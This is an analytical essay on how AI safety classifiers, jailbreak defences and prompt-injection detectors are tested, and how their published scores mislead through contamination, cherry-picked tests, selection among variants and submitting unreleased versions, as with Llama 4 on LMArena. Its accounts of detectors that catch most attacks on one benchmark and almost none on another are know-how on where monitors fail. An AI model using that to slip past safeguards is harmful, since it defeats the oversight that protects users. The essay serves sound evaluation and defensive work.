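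The evidence on attacks is also weaker than it looks. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the new system and 13 in 695,000 on the older design, a rate nearly four times as high. But at the older rate, 198,000 attempts would yield only 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time (assuming that the attempts were independent, which they weren't). The new system is probably stronger, but one vulnerability is too few to show by how much. According to a footnote, experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate designs, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Government institutes also attacked versions of the system, but the paper only thanks them and doesn't report their results separately.

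### Filters with several stages

A two-stage filter needs a recall figure for the whole chain. Cunningham and colleagues describe such a filter at OpenAI, where a fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second classifier that needs more compute examines only the conversations that pass. If the first stage catches 95% of dangerous conversations and the second catches 85% of those it receives, the system catches 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%, of them. A reader who sees the two figures separately might remember the 95%.

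Anthropic's paper does not give the exact share of attacks flagged by the first stage of its intermediate two-stage design. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold so that it flagged "the vast majority" of examples from internal attack data. Attacks that the first stage misses never reach the stronger classifier, so the missing figure limits the recall of the whole system.

Developers also carry safeguards over from one product to the next. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes the image generator's core safeguards as based on the same foundations as those of version 1.5. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published less than five months later, describes that version's safeguards as based on those of version 2.0, with additions for new risks. Recall measured on an earlier version is therefore only a first guess at recall on a later one.

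### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run with their own written policy. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger model reached 46.3% "multi-policy accuracy" on an internal test.

OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference label for every policy, so a score of 46.3% doesn't mean the model did worse than guessing. The company doesn't disclose how many policies it used. If the model judged each one independently and equally well, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, or 96% with twenty. Readers can't inspect the test set, and they don't know its size or whether the errors were mostly misses or mostly false alarms.

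The figure is more useful for comparing models. The smaller model scored 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for OpenAI's much larger gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for the general-purpose model from which OpenAI made the larger classifier. Safety Reasoner, a model OpenAI has not released, scored highest, at 52.2%. OpenAI describes it as a core component of its own safeguards, so the published scores for gpt-oss-safeguard don't measure the protection in OpenAI's products.

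OpenAI also gives F1 scores on two public test sets. The larger model got 82.9 on the company's 2022 moderation set and 79.3 on ToxicChat, where the smaller one did slightly better at 79.9. OpenAI used its internal policies for the first set and a short prompt adapted from some of them for the second. The technical report includes neither the policies nor the prompt, so an outsider running the same model on the same examples could get a different score.

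Only two of the ten tables in OpenAI's technical report concern classification. The other eight show how the models behave as chatbots. OpenAI advises against using them that way, but tested it because it can't prevent it. One of these eight tables covers 14 languages, including Swahili. A buyer reading quickly could take it as evidence that the classifier works in those languages, although OpenAI warns that the scores don't directly measure classification.

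The omissions matter less than they would for a closed product, because a platform can download the model, write its own policy, and measure recall and false positives on its own traffic. OpenAI admits that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform this one, but gives no figures for the difference.

### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images

Platforms find known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have verified. New images have no fingerprint on file, so platforms need a classifier to find them. OpenAI (2026) released such a classifier on 16 November 2026 with a model card, a short document that explains what a model is for and how its developer built and tested it. One of the two sample cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) was for a detector of toxic comments.

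OpenAI's model card has separate sections on removing duplicates, offline tests, demographic groups, live traffic, trials by partners and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, highlight the demographic results. The main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing a Black child, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. They caution that the effect on real children depends on whether the test set resembles real material. Even so, a platform can act on this result, such as by lowering its threshold and paying for more human review.

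The live results are harder to interpret. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that on images uploaded by users, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also reported that images flagged by the classifier were about twice as likely to contain abuse as those flagged by the existing tool. These are nearly the same result, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9. Neither figure gives the precision itself, which could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 77%. They don't give recall either, since both tools could miss the same large share of abusive images. Nearly halving the number of flags still benefits the reviewers who have to look at these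 images.

Three companies that tried the classifier early each reported a different measure:

- Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This is precision at a high threshold, on one company's traffic.
- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier.
- SafetyKit found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is recall for one type of content.

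El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* soon told readers in Uruguay that reviewers had confirmed 72% of alerts, without mentioning fal or that the figure covered only high-confidence flags.

ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) adds that, according to the card, the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children, OpenAI hasn't tested it on video, and precision on a prepared test set can be very different from precision on real traffic. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety tools, calls the card the first for any CSAM classifier. ROOST is not a neutral judge, since it connected the classifier to its own software for the launch, and Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* lists OpenAI among the companies that formed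 ROOST.

Few outsiders could repeat the offline test, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted data from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of such material. In the card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks.

### What sellers of child-safety classifiers leave out

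Seven months before that card appeared, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) complained in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that the companies behind these products documented almost nothing. A platform's engineer typically couldn't even find out which of two basic methods a product used. Some classifiers learn from confirmed abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The second method avoids handling illegal images but can miss abuse where the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit.

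They ask developers to publish the basic technical specification and performance on photographs and on AI-generated images, with error rates by skin tone, gender, age and region. They also want to know whether a product does worse on video than on still images. For classifiers that look for grooming, where an adult gains a child's trust to abuse them, they ask whether the training conversations were real or synthetic and how the classifier handles several languages. For self-harm classifiers, they ask how the classifier distinguishes a young person seeking support from content that encourages self-harm.

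Without such information, they argue, safety teams set thresholds wrongly, send the wrong images to human reviewers, or give up on the tools. They base this partly on their own experience and don't count the teams affected. The claim is plausible, though, because the right threshold depends so much on a platform's traffic.

François and colleagues blame the market for how little documentation classifier developers publish. Hundreds of general-purpose AI models compete for developers, so good documentation can win users. There is a little evidence for this, since *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 model cards and found that they had a moderate effect on downloads. By contrast, fewer than five commercial products detect new abuse images, and two of them, Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API, make up the overwhelming majority of those that platforms disclose using. There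 are also few buyers, and switching is expensive, so a seller has little reason to publish a model card.

### The unravelling argument

Economists have a well-known reason to expect sellers to disclose even when no law requires it, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out in 1981. Suppose many sellers offer classifiers whose recall is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Each seller knows its own recall and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay in proportion to the recall they expect.

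If every seller stays silent, buyers expect the average, 50%. Every seller above 50% then gains by publishing. Once they have published, buyers know that the silent sellers lie between 0 and 50% and expect 25% from them. Now the sellers between 25% and 50% gain by publishing, which lowers the expectation to 12.5%, and so on. The silence "unravels" until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers can treat silence as proof of a bad product.

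The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose that publishing costs a seller as much as 10 points of recall are worth. If every seller with recall below *t* stays silent, buyers expect a silent seller's recall to be *t*/2. A seller at *t* is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when *t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* is 20 and every seller below 20% stays silent. The table gives the same calculation for two other changes, made one at a time.

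| Change to the assumptions | Sellers who stay silent |
|---|---|
| None | Only the very worst |
| Publishing costs as much as 10 points of recall are worth | Those below 20% |
| Half of buyers don't notice silence and assume the average, 50% | Those below 33% |
| Half of sellers have never measured their recall, and buyers can't tell which | Those who have measured it and are below 41%, and all who haven't |

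In the last case, silence is only weak evidence of a bad product, because many silent sellers are ordinary companies that have never run the test.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Rodriguez and colleagues name fear of criticism, and even of legal liability, as a major obstacle to publishing child safety results. A figure like 61.3% shows why, since OpenAI now has a documented racial gap, while its rivals may have a larger one that nobody can see. ROOST calls this a "tragedy of first movers", in which nobody wants to publish first because testing is difficult and the law restricts the material. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, points out that documentation of a model's safeguards also helps offenders find the models with weak ones.

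Developers also offer little proof of the figures they publish. Anthropic let outsiders attack its system, which tested its claim about universal jailbreaks, but only Anthropic could measure the refusal rate on its own traffic. Anyone can run gpt-oss-safeguard on ToxicChat, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the 46.3% figure. If buyers can't check results, a seller with a poor classifier can publish a good figure, so honest sellers gain less by publishing theirs.

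The argument also assumes that sellers know how good their products are. A seller may know its recall on a prepared test set but not on a customer's traffic, and it can't calculate recall by skin tone if nobody has labelled the images for it. François and colleagues go further and call it an open secret that "no one can say how well those algorithms work". If they are right, some sellers are silent because they don't know how well their products work, rather than to hide a bad result, though buyers are left uninformed in both cases.

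Buyers must also be able to punish sellers that don't publish test results. A platform that distrusts one such seller of CSAM classifiers has had only a few alternatives, and most of those sellers haven't published results either. The platform could refuse them all, but then it would have no way to detect new abuse images.

All four assumptions fail badly in this market, so the general silence before November 2026 was poor evidence that any particular product was worse than another. The market argument doesn't explain OpenAI's card very well either, because OpenAI gives the classifier for free to organisations it has vetted. It may have published the card to improve its reputation or to protect children better, but neither motive puts much pressure on a company whose business is selling such a classifier. Still, OpenAI has shown that a developer can test such a classifier by age, race and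 sex and publish the results, so a seller with similar access to data now has less excuse for not doing the same.

A missing number in an otherwise detailed document is more suspicious than a missing document, because adding one number takes little effort. OpenAI published only gpt-oss-safeguard's F1 on ToxicChat, although calculating F1 requires precision and recall, or the counts behind them. Outsiders could have checked the recall at least roughly, since both the model and the test set are public. The most likely reason for leaving it out is that researchers customarily report F1 and few readers object, in which case the assumption that buyers notice what is missing does not hold here.

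Anthropic published favourable figures for its classifiers in January 2026, including the weights used to combine their scores. When Amodei admitted in November that the company's misuse classifiers were not yet good enough, he gave no figures. The January figures can't show how large the shortfall is, because they cover weapons questions put to an older model and were published without a standard for what would be good enough.

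ROOST has tried to make missing information about classifiers harder to overlook. Its free moderation software, Coop, includes a model card by default for every outside classifier it supports. If the developer has supplied nothing, the moderator sees a card with empty fields.

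## How can a public test set be gamed?

Published scores can still be misleading. Gaming means raising a test score without improving the protection it is supposed to measure. The term includes unintentional inflation, because an inflated score misleads customers either way.

| Route | Why the score rises | Does it take intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on test items or near copies | The classifier has memorised the answers | No, it often happens while collecting data |
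| Training on data from the same source | The classifier has learned the quirks of that source | No |
| Choosing the best of many variants | The winner is partly lucky | No, ordinary development works this way |
| Reporting only favourable test sets or measures | Readers don't see the bad results | Usually, though some omissions are just custom |
| Defining harm so that the product fits | Some misses no longer count as misses | No, the definition may be sincere |
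| Submitting a version that customers don't get | The score belongs to a different product | Usually, though mix-ups happen |

### Training on the test items

Public test sets are on the same websites as training data, so a developer that gathers every collection of harmful prompts it can find may gather the test as well. This happened with Baszta, a Polish safety classifier whose training data included the test portion of PL-Guard, a public Polish test set, and its adversarial version. Baszta then had an F1 of 0.997 for detecting unsafe text in PL-Guard and scored no lower on the adversarial version. *Baszta* (2026) attributes these results to memorisation and excludes them. If nobody had searched the training data, the classifier would have appeared nearly perfect, even on disguised text.

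Partial overlap between training data and a test set is harder to notice. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that another classifier's developers searched its 736,803 training texts for test items. They found overlap for 21.3% of the prompts in the Aegis-2.0 test set and 27.1% of a Russian set of prompt injections, but only 0.07% of an English set translated from the same original items. A search for matching text doesn't detect translations, so a low overlap figure doesn't prove that the training data is free of test items.

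Training data that overlaps with a public test set doesn't always help a classifier on other tests. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors that screen what an AI agent's tools return, such as emails and calendar entries, for injected instructions. One detector, PIGuard, catches 95.1% of the attacks in the public test set BIPIA at a 1% false positive rate, and the next best catches 57.2%. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data. On AgentDojo, a test built from simulated office, banking and travel tasks, PIGuard catches 2.1% of the attacks.

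PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions in a third collection, InjecAgent, but only as short standalone prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the rest. Training on an attack apparently helps a classifier catch it only when the test presents it in the same form.

Outside evaluators can also be misled. Liu cites a 2025 comparison of nine detectors that concluded from BIPIA results that PIGuard detects indirect prompt injection effectively. The evaluators chose BIPIA themselves, but PIGuard's developer had trained on it.

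A perfect score is a reason to check for contamination. ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector, has an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data. *GuardNet* (2026) takes this as evidence of memorisation, but a very easy test could produce the same score.

Test designers can prevent some of these accidents. Shire and Kim put every paraphrase and disguised version of a prompt into the same portion of PIDS-Bench, so that near copies of a test item can't turn up in the training portion. This doesn't help if a developer trains on the whole benchmark.

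### Training on data from the same source

A developer can exclude every test item from training and still train on very similar items, because many safety datasets derive from a few older ones. *ExpGuard* (2026), which introduces a dataset for specialised fields, reports that 18.6% of its examples have a near duplicate in the BeaverTails dataset, compared with 5.1% for the data behind WildGuard. ExpGuard's dataset and BeaverTails overlap because they drew on the same earlier collection of conversations. *Benchmark Contamination* calls this kind of exposure "derivative" and notes that hiding the test doesn't prevent it, because the source material is already public.

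A classifier can also learn to recognise where a prompt came from instead of whether it is harmful. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) combines 18 prompt datasets, six of which contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A classifier trained on all of them could do well by learning which dataset each prompt came from, perhaps from the prompt's length or opening words. The usual random split between training and test data rewards this, because both parts contain prompts from every dataset. A stricter test leaves one whole dataset out of training and uses it for testing. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which the random split gave an area under the curve several points higher than the stricter test.

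The best controlled experiment on this route concerns chatbots. Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena) is a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, trained the same model three times, with conversations from the site making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons respectively. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the gain didn't carry over.

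Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI model as judge, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on the live site. That is a fair point about Chatbot Arena, but it gives buyers of safety classifiers little reassurance, because the public test sets for those classifiers are also fixed.

Training on data similar to a test isn't wrong in itself, because it will protect a customer better if the test resembles that customer's real traffic. Horizon-Labs was the detector that did best on AgentDojo in Liu's comparison. Liu found no overlap between its training data and the tests, but its developers had trained it on inputs that look like an agent's. The score misleads only to the extent that real traffic differs from the test.

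### Choosing the best of many variants

Suppose that a developer trains 50 variants of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 85%, and tests them all on 450 items, the size of XSTest. The standard error of each score is

√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 450) = 0.0168, or about 1.7 percentage points

About two thirds of the scores will therefore fall between 83.3% and 86.7% by luck alone. If the variants' errors are independent, the highest of 50 scores will be on average 2.25 standard errors, or 3.8 points, above the true value. The developer publishes 88.8%, but the winning variant will score about 85% on new items of the same kind.

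The table shows the expected gain, in percentage points, for other numbers of variants and for the sizes of the three public test sets described earlier. All the figures are based on an assumed true accuracy of 85%.

| Variants tried | XSTest (450 items) | WildGuardTest (1,699 prompts) | ToxicChat (5,083 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
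| 1,000 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

Picking the best-scoring of many variants can inflate recall more than accuracy, because recall is calculated from fewer items. If 50 variants each had a true recall of 85%, the highest score on ToxicChat's roughly 350 harmful prompts would be about 4.3 points too high on average.

Selecting among real variants gains less, because they tend to fail on the same items. If the test happens to contain many items that are easy for all the variants, every score rises together, and picking the highest gains nothing from that. Selection benefits only from luck that differs between variants. When the errors of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, the gain from 50 variants falls from 3.8 points to 1.2. Two such variants would disagree (one right and the other wrong) on about 11 of the 450 items, compared with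 about 115 if their errors were independent.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this for 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. The difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which would cut the 3.8 points to 2.4. The classifiers had quite different designs, so 50 variants from one team would probably be more alike and gain even less.

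A team can inflate its score without cheating if it trains several versions of a classifier, tests them all on the public set and keeps the best one. That version may really be better, in which case the team is right to choose it, but part of its score is likely to be luck. The team can remove this inflation by testing the chosen version once on fresh items and publishing that score.

### What repeated testing gives away

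The calculation above assumes that the developer trains all 50 variants before seeing any scores. In practice, developers look at each score before designing the next variant, which can make the problem much worse.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competitions such as those on Kaggle, a website where participants submit answers to a test with hidden labels and see their score. The attacker submits random guesses many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept submission matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 random submissions against 450 hidden labels, the combined answer would score about 80%, by a rough calculation. On other items, its accuracy would be 50%, because the attacker guessed without looking at any items.

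Their remedy, the Ladder, limits what each score reveals. It works as follows:

1. The organiser sets a margin, for example one percentage point.
2. If a new submission beats the participant's previous best by more than the margin, the organiser releases the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, the organiser just repeats the previous best score.

A participant whose submission is slightly better or worse than their previous best learns only that it didn't beat that score by the required margin. With a margin of one point, a participant can receive at most about 100 new scores, however many submissions they make. Under the attack, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test items. The Ladder's error is at most proportional to (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). With 4,000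 test items, going from 10 to 1,000 submissions multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by about 1.13.

Blum and Hardt also recalculated the rankings of a Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. Only a few of the top ten changed places, so honest participants would have lost little. But the guarantee is weak for small tests. With 450 items, the cube root of 1/450 is 0.13, or 13 points, before the logarithm makes it larger. Participants can also open extra accounts, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

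*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout. The developer can see the training set but can query a second data set, the holdout, only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. When the developer asks how accurate a classifier is, Thresholdout compares its accuracy on the two sets. If the figures are close, it returns the one from the training set, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, the classifier has probably overfitted, and Thresholdout returns the holdout figure with random noise added. Each noisy answer uses up part of a fixed budget, and Thresholdout stops answering when the budget is gone. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of the size of the holdout.

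Both methods need somebody to keep the labels private and control the answers. They can't protect XSTest or BIPIA, because developers can download the labels and calculate their exact scores as often as they like.

### Less overfitting than feared

The theory describes the worst case, and studies of ordinary machine learning have found much milder effects. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set for a collection of small images that researchers had been reusing for years, following the original design as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models, but it fell less for the newer ones. Overuse of the old test should have made it fall more for the newer models, since they had had the most opportunity to adapt to that test. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) repeated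 the experiment on the larger ImageNet collection. The models stayed in almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new test.

Kaggle allows a cleaner comparison because it splits each hidden test set into a public part, whose scores participants see throughout the competition, and a private part that decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions, one of which had received more than 35,000 submissions. The gaps that might come from overfitting were typically below one percentage point of accuracy, even among the top submissions.

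Similarity between models is one explanation. Another, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that a developer who only checks whether the latest version is clearly better than the last is more or less following the Ladder without knowing it.

The Kaggle results offer only limited reassurance about safety classifiers. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set, and XSTest, WildGuardTest and ToxicChat all fall short of that. Most of the competitions with large gaps between public and private scores had very small test sets or a split that wasn't random. Kaggle's participants also couldn't see the labels, so the study doesn't cover developers that train on the answers.

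The bigger difference is that Kaggle normally draws both parts at random from the same pool, whereas after a safety classifier is tested, attackers look for prompts it hasn't learned to catch. Even the image classifiers, which faced no attacker, lost accuracy on a careful copy of their own test, although they kept their order. By contrast, Liu ranked the prompt-injection detectors on BIPIA and on AgentDojo and found a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The comparison is a little unfair because AgentDojo isn't a copy of BIPIA, but a customer's traffic also differs from BIPIA.

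Reusing a test set is therefore probably less of a concern for safety classifiers than training on it or on closely related data. Roelofs and colleagues reach a similar view of machine learning in general, and suspect that changes in the data matter more than reuse. When a buyer compares two classifiers that score a point or two apart on 450 prompts, the difference may still be due to luck.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

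The best-documented case of choosing among variants comes from Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues examined the comparisons shown on the site between January and March 2025 and found 10 unreleased models from Google and 27 from Meta, which launched Llama 4 shortly afterwards. A developer could test many versions under false names, see their scores and release the one it preferred, while the other scores stayed private.

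To test how much this helps, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replies that the margins of error overlap. With margins of about 20 points each, chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. But a developer that can choose the higher score benefits from this chance variation. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and some of that gap probably reflects a real difference between them.

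The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena says that they chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. In its own simulation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, also says that the original simulation does not distinguish picking a lucky variant from picking a better one, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a leaderboard's purpose.

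Arena's argument is stronger, at least on luck. Its figure of 11 points matches the best-of-50 calculation if the standard error is about 5 points. Arena also keeps collecting votes after a model's release, which reduces the effect of luck on the model's score. A fixed test set adds no new data, so a classifier that was lucky on 450 public prompts keeps its inflated score.

Neither side is neutral, as Arena runs the leaderboard and many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on it. Arena also stressed that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed by this reply because it doesn't address the case of a company that tests dozens of versions and releases only the one that scores best.

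Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and cap the number of private variants, perhaps at three. The policy LMArena (2025) published in September still allows several private variants and sets no fixed cap, but it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release.

### Favourable tests, measures and definitions

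A developer can also test one finished classifier on many test sets and publish only the best results. For example, if its F1 scores across ten test sets follow a normal distribution with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10 points, the best three will average about 91. Each published score is accurate, and larger test sets wouldn't help, because the classifier really does perform better on some tests than on others.

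Liu's results show how much room there is for gaming. The table gives the share of attacks that each of four detectors caught on each test, at a threshold that flags 1% of that test's harmless items. The third test, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
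| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

Each of the four developers could pick a test on which its detector catches more than 70% of attacks. A reader who saw only those results would think the products were fairly similar.

The choice of measure can also make a classifier look better than it is. Reports on many of Gate's rivals omit the false positive rate, perhaps only out of custom, whereas tuning the threshold separately for each test set is deliberate. One remedy is to commit to the measure and the test data in advance. Goehausen and Sousa fixed the main measure for each dataset beforehand, and Shire and Kim published digital fingerprints of their test files so that outsiders can detect any later change to the split.

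A developer's definition of harm determines which misses count against its classifier. Meta's in-house test for PromptGuard, described in *LlamaFirewall* (2025), measures detection of jailbreak techniques, not harmful content. A plainly worded request for bomb-making instructions uses no such technique, so PromptGuard's score doesn't drop if it lets the request through. This definition is reasonable for a product that works alongside other safeguards, but it will mislead a buyer who takes the score as a measure of protection against harmful requests. Meta built the test from data unlike PromptGuard's training data, and for that reason it gives no scores for competitors. Meta was right to leave them out, since a ranking on such a test would have been hard to interpret.

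Public test sets contain similar choices. All the injected instructions in AgentDojo are meant to make the agent do something, such as send money. BIPIA also includes instructions that only change the form of an answer, for example by having the agent reply in code. A developer that regards these as harmless pranks will prefer AgentDojo, and an outsider can't tell whether it holds that view sincerely or because it is convenient.

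### A version that customers don't get

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that one of the models, Maverick, quickly took second place on LMArena. The version on the leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", wasn't the one that developers could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 comparisons for public review, added the downloadable version to the site and tightened its policy.

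heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* gives Meta's side. The company said that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. The rules didn't expressly forbid customised models, and the name did include the word "Experimental". A Meta vice-president also denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on the tests.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Meta's denial could still be true, because a company can submit a different version to each test without training any version on the answers.

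Antivirus software is a closer parallel to safety classifiers because it also labels items as harmful or harmless and can wrongly apply either label. In April 2015, three test laboratories accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of submitting products that behaved very differently from those its customers used. In a joint statement, *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, the laboratories revoked all the certifications and rankings that Qihoo had earned from them that year.

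Qihoo's software contained four detection engines, one of them licensed from a rival, Bitdefender. Cluley reports in *Revealed* that the laboratories found Bitdefender's engine switched on and Qihoo's own, QVM, switched off in every product submitted for testing. Customers got the opposite by default, according to The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015). The laboratories said the default settings would give customers considerably less protection and probably more false positives. Some altered versions were on seemingly public parts of Qihoo's websites, so a tester who downloaded the product instead of accepting a copy from the company could still have got an altered version.

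South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reports that Qihoo denied supplying a different version and withdrew from the three laboratories' tests. But in a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*, Qihoo said that all Chinese antivirus companies adjust their software for Western laboratories because Western users behave differently online. These defences are consistent only if Qihoo regarded the same software with different settings as the same version. The laboratories also stripped a second Chinese company, Tencent, of its rankings. Softpedia's *Security Vendor Tencent Optimizes Antivirus for Better Independent Test Results* describes Tencent as optimising its product for the tests.

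Later results give an idea of how much the choice of engine can matter. In October 2017, AV-TEST listed Qihoo's product in two configurations. It scored 1 out of 6 for protection with the default engine and 4 with engines from Bitdefender and Avira. Only the second configuration received a certificate.

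## How far do public scores overstate performance?

A public score can overstate a classifier's performance by a few points or by almost the entire score, depending mainly on how much the new test differs from the public one. Training on some of the attack texts raised one detector's score by about 3 points. Other classifiers scored 8 to 17 points lower on prompts from an unfamiliar source, and one detector's recall fell from 95% to 2% on text in an unfamiliar form. But some of the largest drops come from comparing two tests that measure different things.

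Suppose that a classifier catches 90 of 100 harmful prompts in a public test and only 40 of 100 in a new one. There are three main explanations:

- Contamination: the classifier saw some of the public prompts, or close variants, in training, so the 90 was too high.
- Distribution shift: the new prompts differ in kind, perhaps because they are longer or better disguised. Both scores may be accurate, each for its own kind of prompt.
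- Label disagreement: the new test counts as harmful some prompts that the classifier's policy allows, so some of the 60 misses are correct answers under that policy.

If a public score overstates performance because of contamination, a buyer should distrust the score. If the cause is distribution shift, the buyer needs a test on its own traffic. If the cause is label disagreement, the buyer should compare policies before looking at scores.

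### Ten classifiers on 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The public prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks that circulated online in 2022 and 2023, and harmless conversations. About half of the new prompts present the request as business or research, such as a company security review or thesis work.

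Qwen3Guard-8B, a classifier from Alibaba, had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that contamination may have made the public scores misleading, but acknowledges that the study can't prove this and that distribution shift could explain the gap.

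With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. That could explain all of Granite's drop, but far from all of Qwen3Guard's.

The mix of prompts is a bigger problem. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones (10 of 145). A classifier that rarely flags anything gets most harmless prompts right, so its accuracy will be lower on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts (its recall). Young doesn't give recall separately for the two sets, but the paper's totals are enough to estimate it.

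| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
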